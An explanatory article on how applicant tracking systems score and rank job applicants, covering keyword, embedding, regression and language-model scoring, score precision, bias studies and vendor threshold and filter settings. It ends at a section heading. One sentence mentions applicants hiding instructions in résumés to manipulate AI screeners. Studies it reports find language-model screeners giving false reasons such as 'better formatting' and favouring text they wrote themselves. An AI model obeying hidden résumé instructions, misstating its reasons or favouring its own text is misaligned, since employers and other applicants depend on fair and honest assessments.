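# When a résumé score becomes a filter: ranking and selection in applicant tracking systems

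## What hiring software does with an application

An applicant tracking system (ATS) is software that employers use to collect, sort and review job applications and record decisions on them. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a study by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, cites a finding by the résumé-software firm Jobscan that 99% of Fortune 500 companies had an ATS.

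Many applicant tracking systems compare each application with the job posting, give it a number or label, and show recruiters a list with the highest-scoring applicants first. Vendors describe the score as information for the person who makes the decision. In The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026), Workday, a large vendor whose software handled almost one million applications a day in 2024, stated that its AI tools make no hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control. Many applicants suspect that a machine rejected them, and this is compatible with the vendors' account. Even if an employer never told its software to reject anyone, a recruiter may stop reading at the 40th applicant and never see the 300th.

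Suppose an employer advertises one vacancy, 400 people apply, and one recruiter handles the applications. There are eight interview places, so 392 applicants won't get an interview whatever the software does. At two minutes each, reading all 400 applications would take 13 hours and 20 minutes. The recruiter will probably find eight plausible candidates much sooner than that.

### One application, step by step

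The applicant fills in a web form and uploads a résumé. The ATS extracts the text and sorts it into database fields (employers, job titles, dates, degrees, skills), a step called parsing. The later steps work largely from this extracted record, so parsing errors can affect them too. CIO's *Five insider secrets for beating applicant tracking systems* describes a test that Bersin & Associates, a research firm, ran in the early 2010s. The firm wrote an ideal résumé for a clinical-scientist post and submitted it to an ATS from Taleo, then a leading vendor. The software lost one of the candidate's jobs because the date came before the employer's name, and it missed several degrees. The résumé scored 43% for relevance. The test shows how a formatting choice can look like a missing qualification, but one résumé in one system more than a decade ago can't establish how often parsers fail today.

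The software next applies knockout rules, which automatically remove applications that fail an explicit condition, such as having a required licence. The form asks whether the applicant may legally work in the country, holds the required certificate or can take a particular shift. A "no" can lead to immediate rejection, according to College Recruiter's *Why You Didn't Hear Back*, an opinion piece from a job site for students and recent graduates.

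The software compares the extracted record of each remaining application with the job posting and calculates a score. Recruiters may see this score as a number out of 100, a row of stars, or a band such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The list is often already sorted by score when they log in.

The recruiter then opens an application, reads it, and either advances or rejects the applicant. College Recruiter says recruiters usually read the top ten or twenty applications out of a hundred, but this is a practitioner's impression without data. Once someone is hired, the recruiter closes the vacancy and the ATS sends all remaining applicants the same email about moving forward with other candidates. That email can go both to applicants the recruiter read and rejected and to those whose applications nobody opened.

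### Matching and scoring

Matching means comparing an application with a job's stated requirements one by one. Suppose the posting asks for a professional licence, three years' experience and a second language. The result might be that an applicant has the licence and four years' experience but lacks the language. A recruiter can check each finding against the résumé, and can phone the applicant to ask about the language.

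A compatibility score is a number or label that sums up the match and allows applicants to be compared. It can rank 400 people, which a list of met and unmet criteria cannot do by itself, but it loses information. If the three requirements have equal weight, the applicant who lacks the language gets the same score as somebody who speaks it but has no licence, because each meets two of the three. If the law requires a licence for the work, the second applicant cannot take the job at all, while the employer might manage without the language. The score also treats a qualification that the applicant lacks like one that the résumé leaves out or the parser missed, as with the degrees in the Bersin test. Vendors use more elaborate formulas, but any single number loses detail of this kind.

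*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of 40 representative works on recruitment AI, uses "matching" for anything that connects people and jobs, but distinguishes three narrower concepts: qualification (evidence measured against job-related criteria), preference (whether either side is willing) and selection (filtering that materially affects access to work). A system that predicts whether a recruiter will click on a profile does not establish that the person can do the job. Zhao and Wei argue that calling both click predictions and assessments of qualification an "AI match score" makes systems hard to compare and easy to oversell. An employer therefore needs to know what a vendor's score estimates before asking how accurate it is.

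### Three uses of a score

An employer can use the same score in several ways. It can show the score beside the applicant's name and leave the list in order of arrival, sort the list by score so that the recruiter starts with the highest, or let the software act on the score, for example by rejecting everyone below 60 or inviting the top eight. *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), a guide from the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the last of these uses, in which a high score may lead to an interview and a score below a set threshold may lead to rejection before any recruiter has looked at the application.

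Scoring is informational when a reviewer may use or ignore the score and still reads the applications. If the recruiter in the example reads all 400, the score is informational whether it appears beside the names or orders the list, though it may still sway the recruiter's judgement. In autonomous pre-selection, software advances or rejects applicants without a human judging each one. A score threshold does this, and so does a knockout rule, which needs no score.

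The case that causes most of the trouble falls between ranking and filtering. A recruiter sorts 400 applications by score, reads the first 40, finds eight good people and stops. The other 360 are still in the system and anyone could open them, but nobody does. The score has become a de facto filter because it determines in practice which applications the recruiter opens, even though the software has no cutoff set at 40. An applicant in 300th place gets the same result as under a rule that rejects everyone below rank 40. This is arguably worse for the employer than a written threshold, which can at least be inspected, because the recruiter's stopping point can change with that week's workload.

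Employers do not always know whether their hiring software is supporting decisions or making them. DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the regulator concluded that most employers thought of their tools as decision support, although the evidence showed them making solely automated decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's own summary in *Recruitment rewired* is slightly more guarded, saying that many employers that automate recruitment are "likely" relying on such decisions. Its evidence came from more than 30 employers that volunteered to talk between March 2025 and January 2026, and the ICO says it did not carry out an audit. This evidence is enough to show that an employer's description of its tool can be wrong, but not to estimate how often that happens among employers in general.

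### How many people apply, and how many employers screen with AI

Four hundred applicants is moderately above the current average for a vacancy. In August, Daniel Chait, chief executive of the ATS vendor Greenhouse, told Fortune (2026) that its platform had 175,000 live jobs and about 254 applicants per open role. Employ, another vendor, counted 257.6 applications per job in 2025, up from 207.2 the year before, HR Dive reported. Ashby, a third vendor, puts the number at roughly 291 per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021, according to Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026). Ashby's figure is not directly comparable with the other two because it counts applications per hire rather than per opening.

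All three firms sell recruiting software, and their figures are averages, which a few famous employers can pull upwards. Still, the two sets of figures that cover more than one year both show a steep rise. One-click applications and chatbots that apply on a person's behalf are a plausible cause. A spokesman for the job site Indeed told Axios that they produce a "huge volume of noise".

The load on each recruiter is harder to estimate. Chait told Fortune (2025) that the average recruiter's inbox on Greenhouse held over 400 applications at a time, across all vacancies. *Key takeaways from the 2026 Recruiting Benchmarks Report*, published by another vendor, Gem, reports that recruiters manage 13.4 open roles at once and handle 93% more applications than in 2021. Multiplying 13.4 roles by Greenhouse's 254 applicants per role gives about 3,400 applications, many times the number Chait gave a year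 earlier. The vendors have different customers and may not count the same things, so neither figure is a reliable measure of workload. With either workload, a recruiter who has other duties has good reason to stop before reading every application.

Estimates of how many employers use AI to screen applicants vary far more, mainly because the surveys ask different questions. SHRM, the US association of human-resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of organisations used AI somewhere in HR, including 60% of those with at least 5,000 employees, and that 27% used it in recruiting. Recruiting here includes scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements, so at most 27% use AI to score applicants. SHRM did not weight the answers, and it gives the sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.

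Two firms that sell résumé tools report much higher figures, and both have customers who worry about getting past software. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* covers a Resume Genius survey of 1,000 US hiring managers, in which 79% reported AI somewhere in hiring but only 35% named screening or ranking applications. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions, based on responses from 1,000 US human-resources employees in March 2026. The figures closest to measuring AI screening or ranking are SHRM's 27% and Resume Genius's 35%. They suggest that roughly a quarter to a third of US employers use AI for this purpose, with a higher share among the largest.

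Having the software also doesn't prove that an employer screens résumés with AI. Baltimore's city government told The Spokesman-Review that it uses Workday but has not switched on AI résumé screening, and the same is true of parts of the University of Maryland system. Conversely, an employer that ranks applicants by plain keywords may not consider that AI.

### The claim that software rejects 75% of résumés

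Career advisers often repeat that an ATS rejects 75% of résumés before a human sees them. No known study supports the number.

The 75% figure traces back to the CIO article that also describes the Bersin test. The article credits Preptel, a company that sold help with job searches, with the claim that these systems "kill 75 percent of candidates' chances of landing an interview", but gives no method or sample. The quoted wording doesn't refer to automatic rejection, and the article goes on to describe systems misreading résumés and ranking them low, after which recruiters work from the ten or so at the top. In March 2012 Preptel's founder, Jon Ciampi, gave a different statistic in a press release, RecruitingDaily's *How to Beat the Automated Resume Screening System and Get Hired* (2012), saying that the average applicant has a 4 to 5% chance of a "hit" from a computer selection process. That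 is hard to reconcile with 75% unless the two figures measure different things.

Later articles presented the claim as better established. Canadian HR Reporter's *Are some 'skills shortages' being caused by applicant tracking systems?*, published a year after the CIO article, called it research. Fortune's *How to keep your resume from getting lost in cyberspace* (2014) gave it as a "75% rejection rate", which probably came from a Preptel study. Assaf (2020), in *Your Job Application Was Rejected by a Human, Not a Computer*, traced the figure and called it false. *The ATS Resume Rejection Myth*, on the careers blog The Interview Guys, adds that Preptel closed in 2013 without publishing a method, though the blog is a weak source by itself.

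The best-known rebuttal, *Study reveals ATS rarely auto-rejects CVs, debunks 75% myth* (Williams, 2025), relies on interviews with only 25 US recruiters, conducted by Enhancv, which sells a résumé builder. HR Gazette reports that 44% of the systems had AI fit scores, and that 36% of recruiters used the scores as a guide and checked by hand, 8% used them to prioritise, and 56% ignored them. Since 36 and 8 add up to 44, the 56% may largely be recruiters whose systems had no scores to ignore. The 8% is two people. A recruiter can also truthfully say that the software rejects nobody while leaving most of a sorted list unopened. The interviews are reasonable evidence that mass automatic rejection isn't the normal setting, but they give little support to the idea that a person reads most applications.

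### Explicit filters in *Hidden Workers*

The most detailed data on rules that remove applicants come from the Harvard and Accenture study, but they predate today's language models. Fuller and colleagues surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany in January and February 2020. Of these employers, 63% used a recruiting management system, which works alongside the ATS and handles tasks such as scoring; in the United States, 75% did. Over 90% of the employers using one had it filter or rank applicants at the start.

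Typically, the employer named hard requirements, such as a degree or licence, and the software removed everyone who lacked them. It then ranked the rest on softer attributes, such as length of experience or keywords. Some of the hard requirements were proxies for qualities that nobody had measured. Among employers whose systems ranked or filtered, 48% filtered out applicants for middle-skills jobs who had an employment gap of more than six months. A person who had stopped work because of a difficult pregnancy, or moved because the army had posted a spouse elsewhere, was rejected for the gap alone.

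Employers knew that this excluded good people. For high-skills jobs, 88% said their process screened out applicants who could do the job but missed the exact criteria, and 94% said so for middle-skills jobs. These figures are less dramatic than they look because they include "sometimes" as well as "often" and "always", and almost any selection method errs sometimes. More tellingly, 78% of the business leaders estimated that filtering eliminated half or more of their middle-skills candidates. This comes closest to supporting the idea behind the 75% claim, though it rests on executives' guesses, not counts from their systems.

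Employers, not vendors, had usually chosen these criteria. In SHRM's *Is Your Applicant Tracking System Hurting Your Recruiting Efforts?*, Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, attributed the problem to the way recruiters set the software to look for exact matches. Old job descriptions made the problem worse. Fuller and colleagues found that 72% of the employers they surveyed reused the previous posting for a middle-skills job with few or no changes, so requirements accumulated over the years. They recommended replacing "negative" filters, which exclude people for lacking a degree or having an employment gap, with "affirmative" filters, which look for the skills the work needs.

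Fuller and colleagues also asked whether each system ranked applicants or filtered them out on each criterion. The difference is clear if a recruiter reads every application. But when there are 400 applications for eight interview places, ranking someone near the bottom for an employment gap may have the same effect as filtering them out.

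## How a compatibility score is calculated and how precise it is

Suppose the vacancy with 400 applicants is for a payroll officer. The posting reads: "Payroll officer. Payroll certificate and three years' experience required. Must know Excel. Spanish an advantage." One applicant's résumé reads: "Payroll certificate, 2020. Four years running the monthly wages for 200 staff at a bakery chain. Built the spreadsheets that track overtime." A recruiter who knows the job would probably want to meet this person and would ask about Excel and Spanish.

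Hiring software can turn these two texts into a number in at least four ways, and a high number means something different in each. Zhao and Wei note that working systems often combine methods, keeping keyword search and hard filters while adding newer models.

### Weighted keywords

The simplest method counts words. The employer or vendor lists the terms that matter and gives each a weight. The software searches the résumé for each term and adds up the weights of those it finds:

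score = 100 × (sum of weights found) ÷ (sum of all weights)

Suppose a system gives "payroll" a weight of 4, "certificate" 3, "Excel" 2 and "Spanish" 1. One applicant's résumé contains the first two terms, which carry 7 of the 10 points, so it scores 70 out of 100. It also contains "spreadsheets", which earns nothing because it isn't one of the listed terms. A second applicant, who has never worked in payroll, writes "Hoping to start a payroll certificate. Learning Excel and Spanish" and scores 100 because all four terms appear.

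A high score therefore means the résumé contains the listed words, which is weak evidence that the person has done the work. Adding synonyms and calculating years of experience from dates would fix some of these errors, but somebody has to think of each synonym in advance. The advantage is that a recruiter can see exactly why an applicant got 70.

### Similarity of text embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model computes from a text. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The software computes one embedding for the posting (p) and one for the résumé (r), treats each as an arrow, and measures how closely the two arrows point in the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

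cos(p, r) = (p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ) ÷ (√(p₁² + … + pₙ²) × √(r₁² + … + rₙ²))

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each embedding has only three numbers, (2, 1, 2) for the posting and (2, 2, 1) for the résumé. The top of the fraction is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Each arrow has length √9 = 3, so the bottom is 9 and the similarity is 0.89. A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way. A résumé at (1, 2, −2) would get 0, meaning no similarity. A vendor might display 0.89 as "89", but this doesn't mean the applicant meets 89% of the requirements.

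This method can connect "wages" with payroll and "spreadsheets" with Excel without a list of synonyms. A high score means the résumé and the job posting resemble each other. The sentence "I have no payroll certificate" also resembles the posting, and the method may barely distinguish it from "I have a payroll certificate."

Some software encodes the résumé and the posting separately, a design that *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (Du and Liu, 2026) calls a dual encoder. An employer can store each résumé's embedding and reuse it for other vacancies. A cross-encoder processes both texts together and can relate individual words in one to words in the other, but it has to process every new pair from scratch.

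The cosine similarity between a CV and a job advertisement can roughly sort candidates. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) ranked CVs for ten jobs this way, and for each job kept 25 close matches and 25 from the middle of the ranking. Nine language models then scored the CVs, and their rankings agreed with this split for 86 to 94% of candidates. The test was fairly easy because it compared the best matches with middling ones, and no human judged whether either method was right.

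### A model trained on past decisions

The employer or vendor can also collect old applications along with what happened to each, for example whether a recruiter invited the person to interview. An algorithm finds the weights that best reproduce those outcomes, and the software applies them to new applicants. In logistic regression, one of the simplest models of this type, the predicted probability of an invitation is

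probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact about the applicant, and each b is a weight learned from the old applications. Suppose training gives a starting value of −2, plus 1.2 for a payroll certificate, 0.2 for each year of experience and 1 for having worked at an accountancy firm. For the bakery applicant, who has the certificate and four years of experience, z = −2 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 0, so the probability is 50%. If those four years had been at an accountancy firm, z would be 1 and the probability 73%. The employer didn't ask for a background in accountancy in the posting, so the extra 23 percentage points come entirely from whom recruiters invited in the past.

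A high score means the applicant resembles people whom recruiters advanced before. Whether the score indicates ability depends on how good those recruiters were and on what the records captured. Zhao and Wei warn that behavioural data mix exposure, preference and qualification together. An applicant whose résumé nobody opened may go into the training data as a failure, just like one whom a recruiter read and rejected. If an earlier system sorted the list that recruiters saw, the new model may partly learn that system's ranking.

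An employer could train the model on job performance instead, using supervisors' ratings or how long people stayed. The score would then predict performance, which is closer to what the employer wants to know. But the employer has this data only for people it hired, so it can't tell how rejected applicants would have done.

### A language model with a rubric

In the newest method, the software sends a large language model the posting, the résumé and a rubric (written criteria with a scale). A rubric in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers how well the candidate's skills fit the job, where 7 means strong alignment in most areas, 5 means the résumé meets some key requirements and 1 means little or no alignment. The prompt in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) contains an instruction to act as a neutral evaluator and criteria such as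 experience in the same or a related industry. The model returns a number, sometimes with reasons, and the software stores it.

For the payroll applicant, the model might mark the certificate and the experience as present, Excel as unclear and Spanish as absent, and return a score of 78. If the software has the model assess each criterion separately and then adds up the results with fixed weights, a recruiter can trace how the score was calculated. If it has the model produce only an overall number, the employer has no formula to inspect.

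Researchers can still estimate the weights from outside. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, used data from the freelance marketplace Malt to generate 10,800 profiles of freelance developers and 16 project descriptions. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the likelihood of hiring for all 172,800 combinations on a ten-point scale. A weighted sum of the profile's attributes accounted for about 90% of the variation in scores, so the model behaved much like a points formula, although nobody had chosen the weights. Too little experience and no previous projects on the platform lowered scores the most. A weighted sum would probably fit real résumés less well, because these profiles were tidy and differed only in a fixed set of attributes.

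A high score from a language model means that the résumé did well on one set of criteria as that model interpreted them. Nobody has checked the score against job performance unless the vendor has done a separate study. Wording also affects scores. When Pagan and colleagues analysed scores for cover letters, similarity to the job advertisement had the strongest effect of 19 features, nearly three times that of readability, the next strongest. Some of this effect may reflect real fit, since a suitable candidate has more to say about the advertised duties, but an applicant can also increase the similarity by repeating the advertisement's phrases.

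Asking for separate findings makes errors easier to spot but doesn't prevent them. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, constructed 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. They started with a résumé that met every requirement, then made versions with up to three required qualifications removed or up to three preferred ones added. Four open-weight models judged each résumé 20 times. Under the rubric, the models reliably noticed added qualifications, but their detection rate for missing required ones ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Applicants can also try to manipulate the models by hiding instructions in their résumés.

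Roy and colleagues also found that scores from 0 to 100 changed more often than grades from 1 to 5 or a choice between "shortlist" and "reject" when three qualifications changed. MiniMax-M3's average score for a software engineer's résumé fell from 72.0 to 59.5 after three requirements were removed, but the model shortlisted both versions every time.

The same score means different things in different models. For each model, Roy and colleagues found the score that best separated its "shortlist" answers from its "reject" answers. This was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer that keeps a threshold of 60 when its vendor changes the model may unintentionally change its hiring policy.

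The method is appealing in large part because it is fast. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini took about five seconds per résumé. At that rate, it would score 400 applications in 34 minutes, while a recruiter would need 13 hours and 20 minutes to read them.

### Scoring applicants separately or together

All four methods can score each applicant separately, which researchers call pointwise scoring. An applicant's score then usually doesn't depend on who else applies, but their rank always does. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 13. About 50 applicants would score above 80 in a pool of 400, but only about 25 in a pool of 200. A recruiter who reads the top 40 would reach an applicant with a score of 80 in the pool of 200 but not in the pool of 400.

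A language model can also choose between two résumés (pairwise comparison) or rank several at once (listwise ranking). Du and Liu argue that scoring each résumé separately (pointwise scoring) wastes computation, because the model reprocesses the posting for every résumé, and that it ignores how applicants compare with each other. But comparing applicants creates new errors, because models can be biased toward a position in the list or a label such as "A", and can miss documents in the middle of a long input.

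Roy and colleagues found strong order effects. Two of their four models, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked the stronger of two résumés less than half the time when it came first. When the models ranked four résumés in all 24 possible orders, the strongest did best when it was listed last. Du and Liu cite earlier work on recommendations in which models instead favoured items near the start, so an employer can't correct for order with one fixed rule. It would have to repeat the comparison in several orders and combine the results, which reduces the saving in computation.

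Four hundred applicants make 79,800 possible pairs. A sorting algorithm needs only a few thousand comparisons, but it depends on consistent answers. If the model picks Ana over Ben, Ben over Carla and Carla over Ana, there is no top applicant, as Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*.

### How precise the top 40 is

The scores that Hoffmann and colleagues collected had a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1.3 out of ten, equivalent to 65 and 13 out of 100. Assume that the payroll officer's 400 applicants have scores with this mean and spread, and that the scores follow a bell curve. The top 40 are the top 10%, which starts 1.28 standard deviations above the mean:

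65 + 1.28 × 13 ≈ 81.7

About 33 applicants lie within three points of that line, roughly 14 above it and 19 below.

Suppose the software scores everybody again, and each result moves three points up or down with equal probability. On average, other applicants replace about eight of the original 40, although nothing about any applicant has changed. Someone with a 95 is still near the top and someone with a 50 is still far from it, but the score can hardly separate an 81 from an 83.

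A shift of three points between scoring rounds is realistic for some models. Pagan and colleagues ran each evaluation four times on a scale from 1 to 10, and the repeated scores had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 on average, depending on the model and the documents. They reasonably call this high reproducibility, but it corresponds to about five points out of 100. If a second round of scoring added random shifts with a standard deviation of five points, about ten of the top 40 would change. Hoffmann and colleagues found much steadier scores, with only 2.48% of pairs varying across three runs, and never by more than one point out of ten. An employer can check how much its own system's scores vary by scoring the same applications twice.

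Repeating an identical request is the least demanding test of a score's consistency. Scores can also shift when the model version changes. *AutoScreen-FW* had several language models score the same résumés. GPT-5.1's scores averaged higher than GPT-5.2's, and more of them were near the top of the scale.

Coarser scores produce ties. If the software rounded the example's scores to whole numbers out of ten, about 25 applicants would have a 9 or 10 and about 64 would have an 8. A top 40 would include all 25 but only 15 of the 64. Unless the employer randomises the order of ties, something like the date of application may decide who gets those 15 places. A 100-point scale mostly hides this problem, because it ranks people even when the differences between them are smaller than the error in the scores.

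### Agreement with recruiters

A vendor might cite agreement with recruiters as evidence that its scores are accurate. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) reports that in a working service, the language model GPT-5.2 mini matched 924 of 927 judgements recruiters recorded on separate aspects of fit, such as seniority. A smaller model that the service trained to imitate it matched 888 (95.79%) overall, but only 86 of the 120 judgements on seniority.

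But the recruiters saw the system's prediction before recording their own judgement, and could simply confirm it. The 927 judgements were also a small, selected set. Recruiters rarely corrected the system, which could mean that it was right or that they accepted its prediction without checking it.

Agreement between language models isn't much better evidence. Pagan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 between their nine models' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the judges in *AutoScreen-FW* agreed only to a limited extent. Differences between the candidate pools probably explain part of this gap. Pagan and colleagues mixed close matches with clearly weaker ones, and agreement is easier to reach on such a mix than on candidates of similar ability. Castleman and colleagues object to using human agreement as a standard, because recruiters also make mistakes and have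 biases.

### Can a model pick the better-qualified applicant?

Castleman and colleagues avoided relying on human judgement by constructing pairs of résumés with a known right answer. They collected 186 job advertisements and, for each one, generated a résumé that met its requirements. They then removed one, two or three required qualifications, or added the same number of preferred ones. In each pair, one candidate had all the other's qualifications and more. Nine language models could choose either candidate or decline to choose.

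The table shows, for five of the models, the percentage of pairs in which each chose the better-qualified candidate. Where there are two numbers, they come from résumés generated by Claude and by Gemini.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93 | 97–99 | 99 |
| GPT-5 | 83–90 | 93–98 | 98–99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88 | 94–96 | 98 |
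| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59 | 74–90 | 86–97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50 | 66–77 | 76–88 |

The best models were therefore good at detecting large differences and somewhat worse at detecting small ones. Most errors were also of the safer type. For the median model, 93% of errors were cases where it declined to choose, and 7% were cases where it picked the weaker candidate. This is less reassuring for an ATS that has to rank everyone, because it can't decline to choose.

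The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and the larger and newer ones did better, so current systems may do better still. But the test was easier than real screening. When Castleman and colleagues used anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit, the rate of correct choices fell by nine percentage points on average. Real applicants also rarely differ so clearly. One may have the certificate while another speaks Spanish, and this type of test cannot establish which one the employer should prefer.

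### Equally qualified applicants

Castleman and colleagues also paired candidates with identical qualifications but different signals of race or gender, such as a name or an award from a professional association. The right answer was to decline to choose. In the software-engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 99% of pairs and GPT-5 in 98%, but Gemma 3 12B did so in only 37% and Llama 3.1 8B in 18%. Some models gave false reasons for their choice, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. When the models had to choose, several picked white men least often, while GPT-5 showed negligible differences.

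In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested scoring directly by writing one résumé for each of 100 jobs in Singapore and making 40 versions of each, changing only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. One version might list Mandarin and Hokkien, another Malay and volunteering at a mosque. Eighteen models scored every résumé from 1 to 100. Since the qualifications were identical, all versions for a job should have tied for the top score.

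For each ethnic and gender group, Tan and colleagues calculated a top-score rate, the share of jobs in which a résumé from that group reached the highest score. The ideal is 100%, but the average was about 30%, and it fell to about 24% when the models had to explain their scores. This measure is strict, because a résumé one point below the top counts as a miss. Still, the earlier example shows how much a few points can matter near 40th place.

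The gap between the best and worst groups was much smaller, at six to seven percentage points on average. Résumés with markers of Chinese men tended to do best and those with markers of Malay women worst. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a robotics club might be relevant to some jobs, but when they changed only the stated language in a test of four models, the version associated with Chinese applicants still won most often. Castleman and colleagues found a different pattern, so an employer can't assume which groups its own system will favour. Even a small average difference can matter once the employer applies a cutoff.

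A test that finds no average difference can also miss large errors for individuals. Roy and colleagues put 80 different Indian names on each résumé and found no statistically significant difference in scores between surnames from constitutionally protected castes and tribes and other surnames. But on one IT résumé with two requirements removed, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. Another model made an error of the same size in the opposite direction. Roy and colleagues chose these cases after seeing the results, so they are not typical, but they show that changing only the surname can move a score by 23 points, far more than the shifts in the precision example.

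### Preference for text by the same model

Many applicants now write with the same language models that employers use for screening. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether this gives applicants an advantage. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools became common and had language models rewrite only the summary at the top. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and chose the stronger.

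After controlling for measures of writing quality, Xu and colleagues found a self-preference bias of 67 to 82% across major models. The bias is the difference between two probabilities, so 82% means that the model picked its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's model were 23 to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own summaries. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17 to 63%.

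The effect in ordinary screening is probably smaller. The models in this experiment saw two short summaries with no work history or job posting, so they had little except style to judge. Pagan and colleagues used fuller applications. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine of those models scored the applications. The most favoured writing model gained 0.45 points on the ten-point scale when the scorers saw only the letter, but the largest average gain fell to 0.12 when they also saw the CV. Self-preference still ranged from almost none for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Language models wrote every letter in Pagan and colleagues' study, so it can't show how much people lose by writing their own.

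A fraction of a point still changed some shortlists. In the worst combination, the better-matched half of the candidates used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs free on a laptop, and the other half used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the 25 better-matched candidates lost their place because of the difference in models. About two more changed places even when everyone used the same model. Pagan and colleagues attribute this to noise in the scores, though the letters may also have added some real information.

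The employer's choice of model matters too. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the least sensitive to which model had written the letter when it was also given the CV, but the most sensitive when it was given only the letter. An employer would therefore have to test a model on the same kinds of documents that its applicants submit.

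## How a sorted list turns into a cutoff

Vendors' help pages describe several ways a score can exclude an applicant. For example, the score may fall below a threshold, which the employer has to switch on, or it may place the applicant below the point where the recruiter stops reading a sorted list.

### Automatic rejection below a threshold

Some systems can reject everyone below a chosen score. *Setting up AI screening criteria*, a guide from the ATS vendor Kula, uses 28 as an example threshold. In Kula's system, the employer sets the threshold for each job. Automatic rejection is off by default, and Kula recommends that employers review scores themselves for a while before turning it on. The software applies knockout rules first, then an optional fraud check, then the score.

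This route is the easiest to audit. Kula's *Managing rejection reasons* says that the software records the reason "Below AI score threshold" and that recruiters can't select this reason themselves. An employer can therefore count how many people the threshold removed. The rejection email is a separate setting, and Kula's *Rejecting a candidate* warns that an employer who sets only the threshold will reject people without emailing them.

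A threshold also turns scoring errors into rejections. Kula's *AI in application screening*, updated in August 2026, discloses that a bug, since fixed, left a résumé's "Languages" section out of the scoring. If an employer had set a threshold, a payroll applicant who listed Spanish there could have lost the chance of an interview because of the bug. Another bug, still unfixed in August, could give an overall score of 100 to someone whose separate ratings included "Low". Kula generally describes its AI as decision support, but advises against telling customers who have set a threshold that the AI never acts automatically.

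Software can act at the top of the list as well. In Aotal, an employer can enable an upper and a lower threshold, so that scores above the upper one automatically trigger one action and scores below the lower one trigger another. Workday's Candidate Fast Lane feature can advance top-rated applicants straight to the hiring manager's review. This doesn't directly reject anyone, but if fast-lane applicants fill all eight interview places, the recruiter has little reason to read the other applications.

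### Filters that hide applicants

A recruiter can also hide low scorers without rejecting them. Employment Hero, which sells HR software, gives the recruiter two sliders to set the lowest and highest match scores on display. UKG's *Filter the Applicant List by Match Score* describes the same control, except that the recruiter first has to add the match filter to the search panel. With the scores in the earlier payroll example, a minimum of 70 leaves about 140 of the 400 applicants on the screen and hides the rest.

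The 260 are still in the system, but the filter hides them while it is on. Employment Hero keeps filters active when a recruiter moves between views and hiring stages, and clears them only when the session ends. A recruiter who sets a minimum for one task could easily keep using the shortened list afterward. Filtering by the answer to a screening question also hides everyone who left that question blank. SquarePeg reduces the risk of forgetting a filter by showing the number of hidden candidates above the list, with a link to clear the filters.

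A default view limited to the top band would have the same effect without any action by the recruiter, but such defaults don't seem to be common. Beamery's *Applicant Review* describes a list that opens with filters off, showing all applicants. SquarePeg restores a recruiter's last hiring-stage filter for each job, but clears other filters when the browser tab is closed.

Grouping by band can come close to such a view, however. Greenhouse groups applicants under labels such as "Strong match", "Good match" and "Limited match", and orders them by application date within each group. Suppose 60 of the 400 payroll applicants are strong matches and the recruiter stops after 40. The recruiter has then seen only strong matches, and the other 20 go unread because of their application dates. Greenhouse states that the tool does not automatically advance or reject anyone. But the same table lets a recruiter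 select many candidates and reject them together, so the recruiter could reject the whole "Limited match" group without opening a résumé.

Applicants whom the software cannot score are particularly likely to be passed over. Greenhouse puts them in a separate group called "Needs manual review", along with people who opted out of AI scoring where the employer allows it. A recruiter who finds eight good candidates among the strong matches may never look there. Beamery shows unscored applicants at the bottom of the list with the label "could not be ranked". According to *Concept*, Workday's 2023 guide to its skills matching, the software may show either "Unable to Score" or "Low" for a résumé in a language other than English or an unsupported format. "Low" is more troubling because a recruiter would naturally read it as a judgement on the applicant.

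### Rejecting everyone left when the vacancy closes

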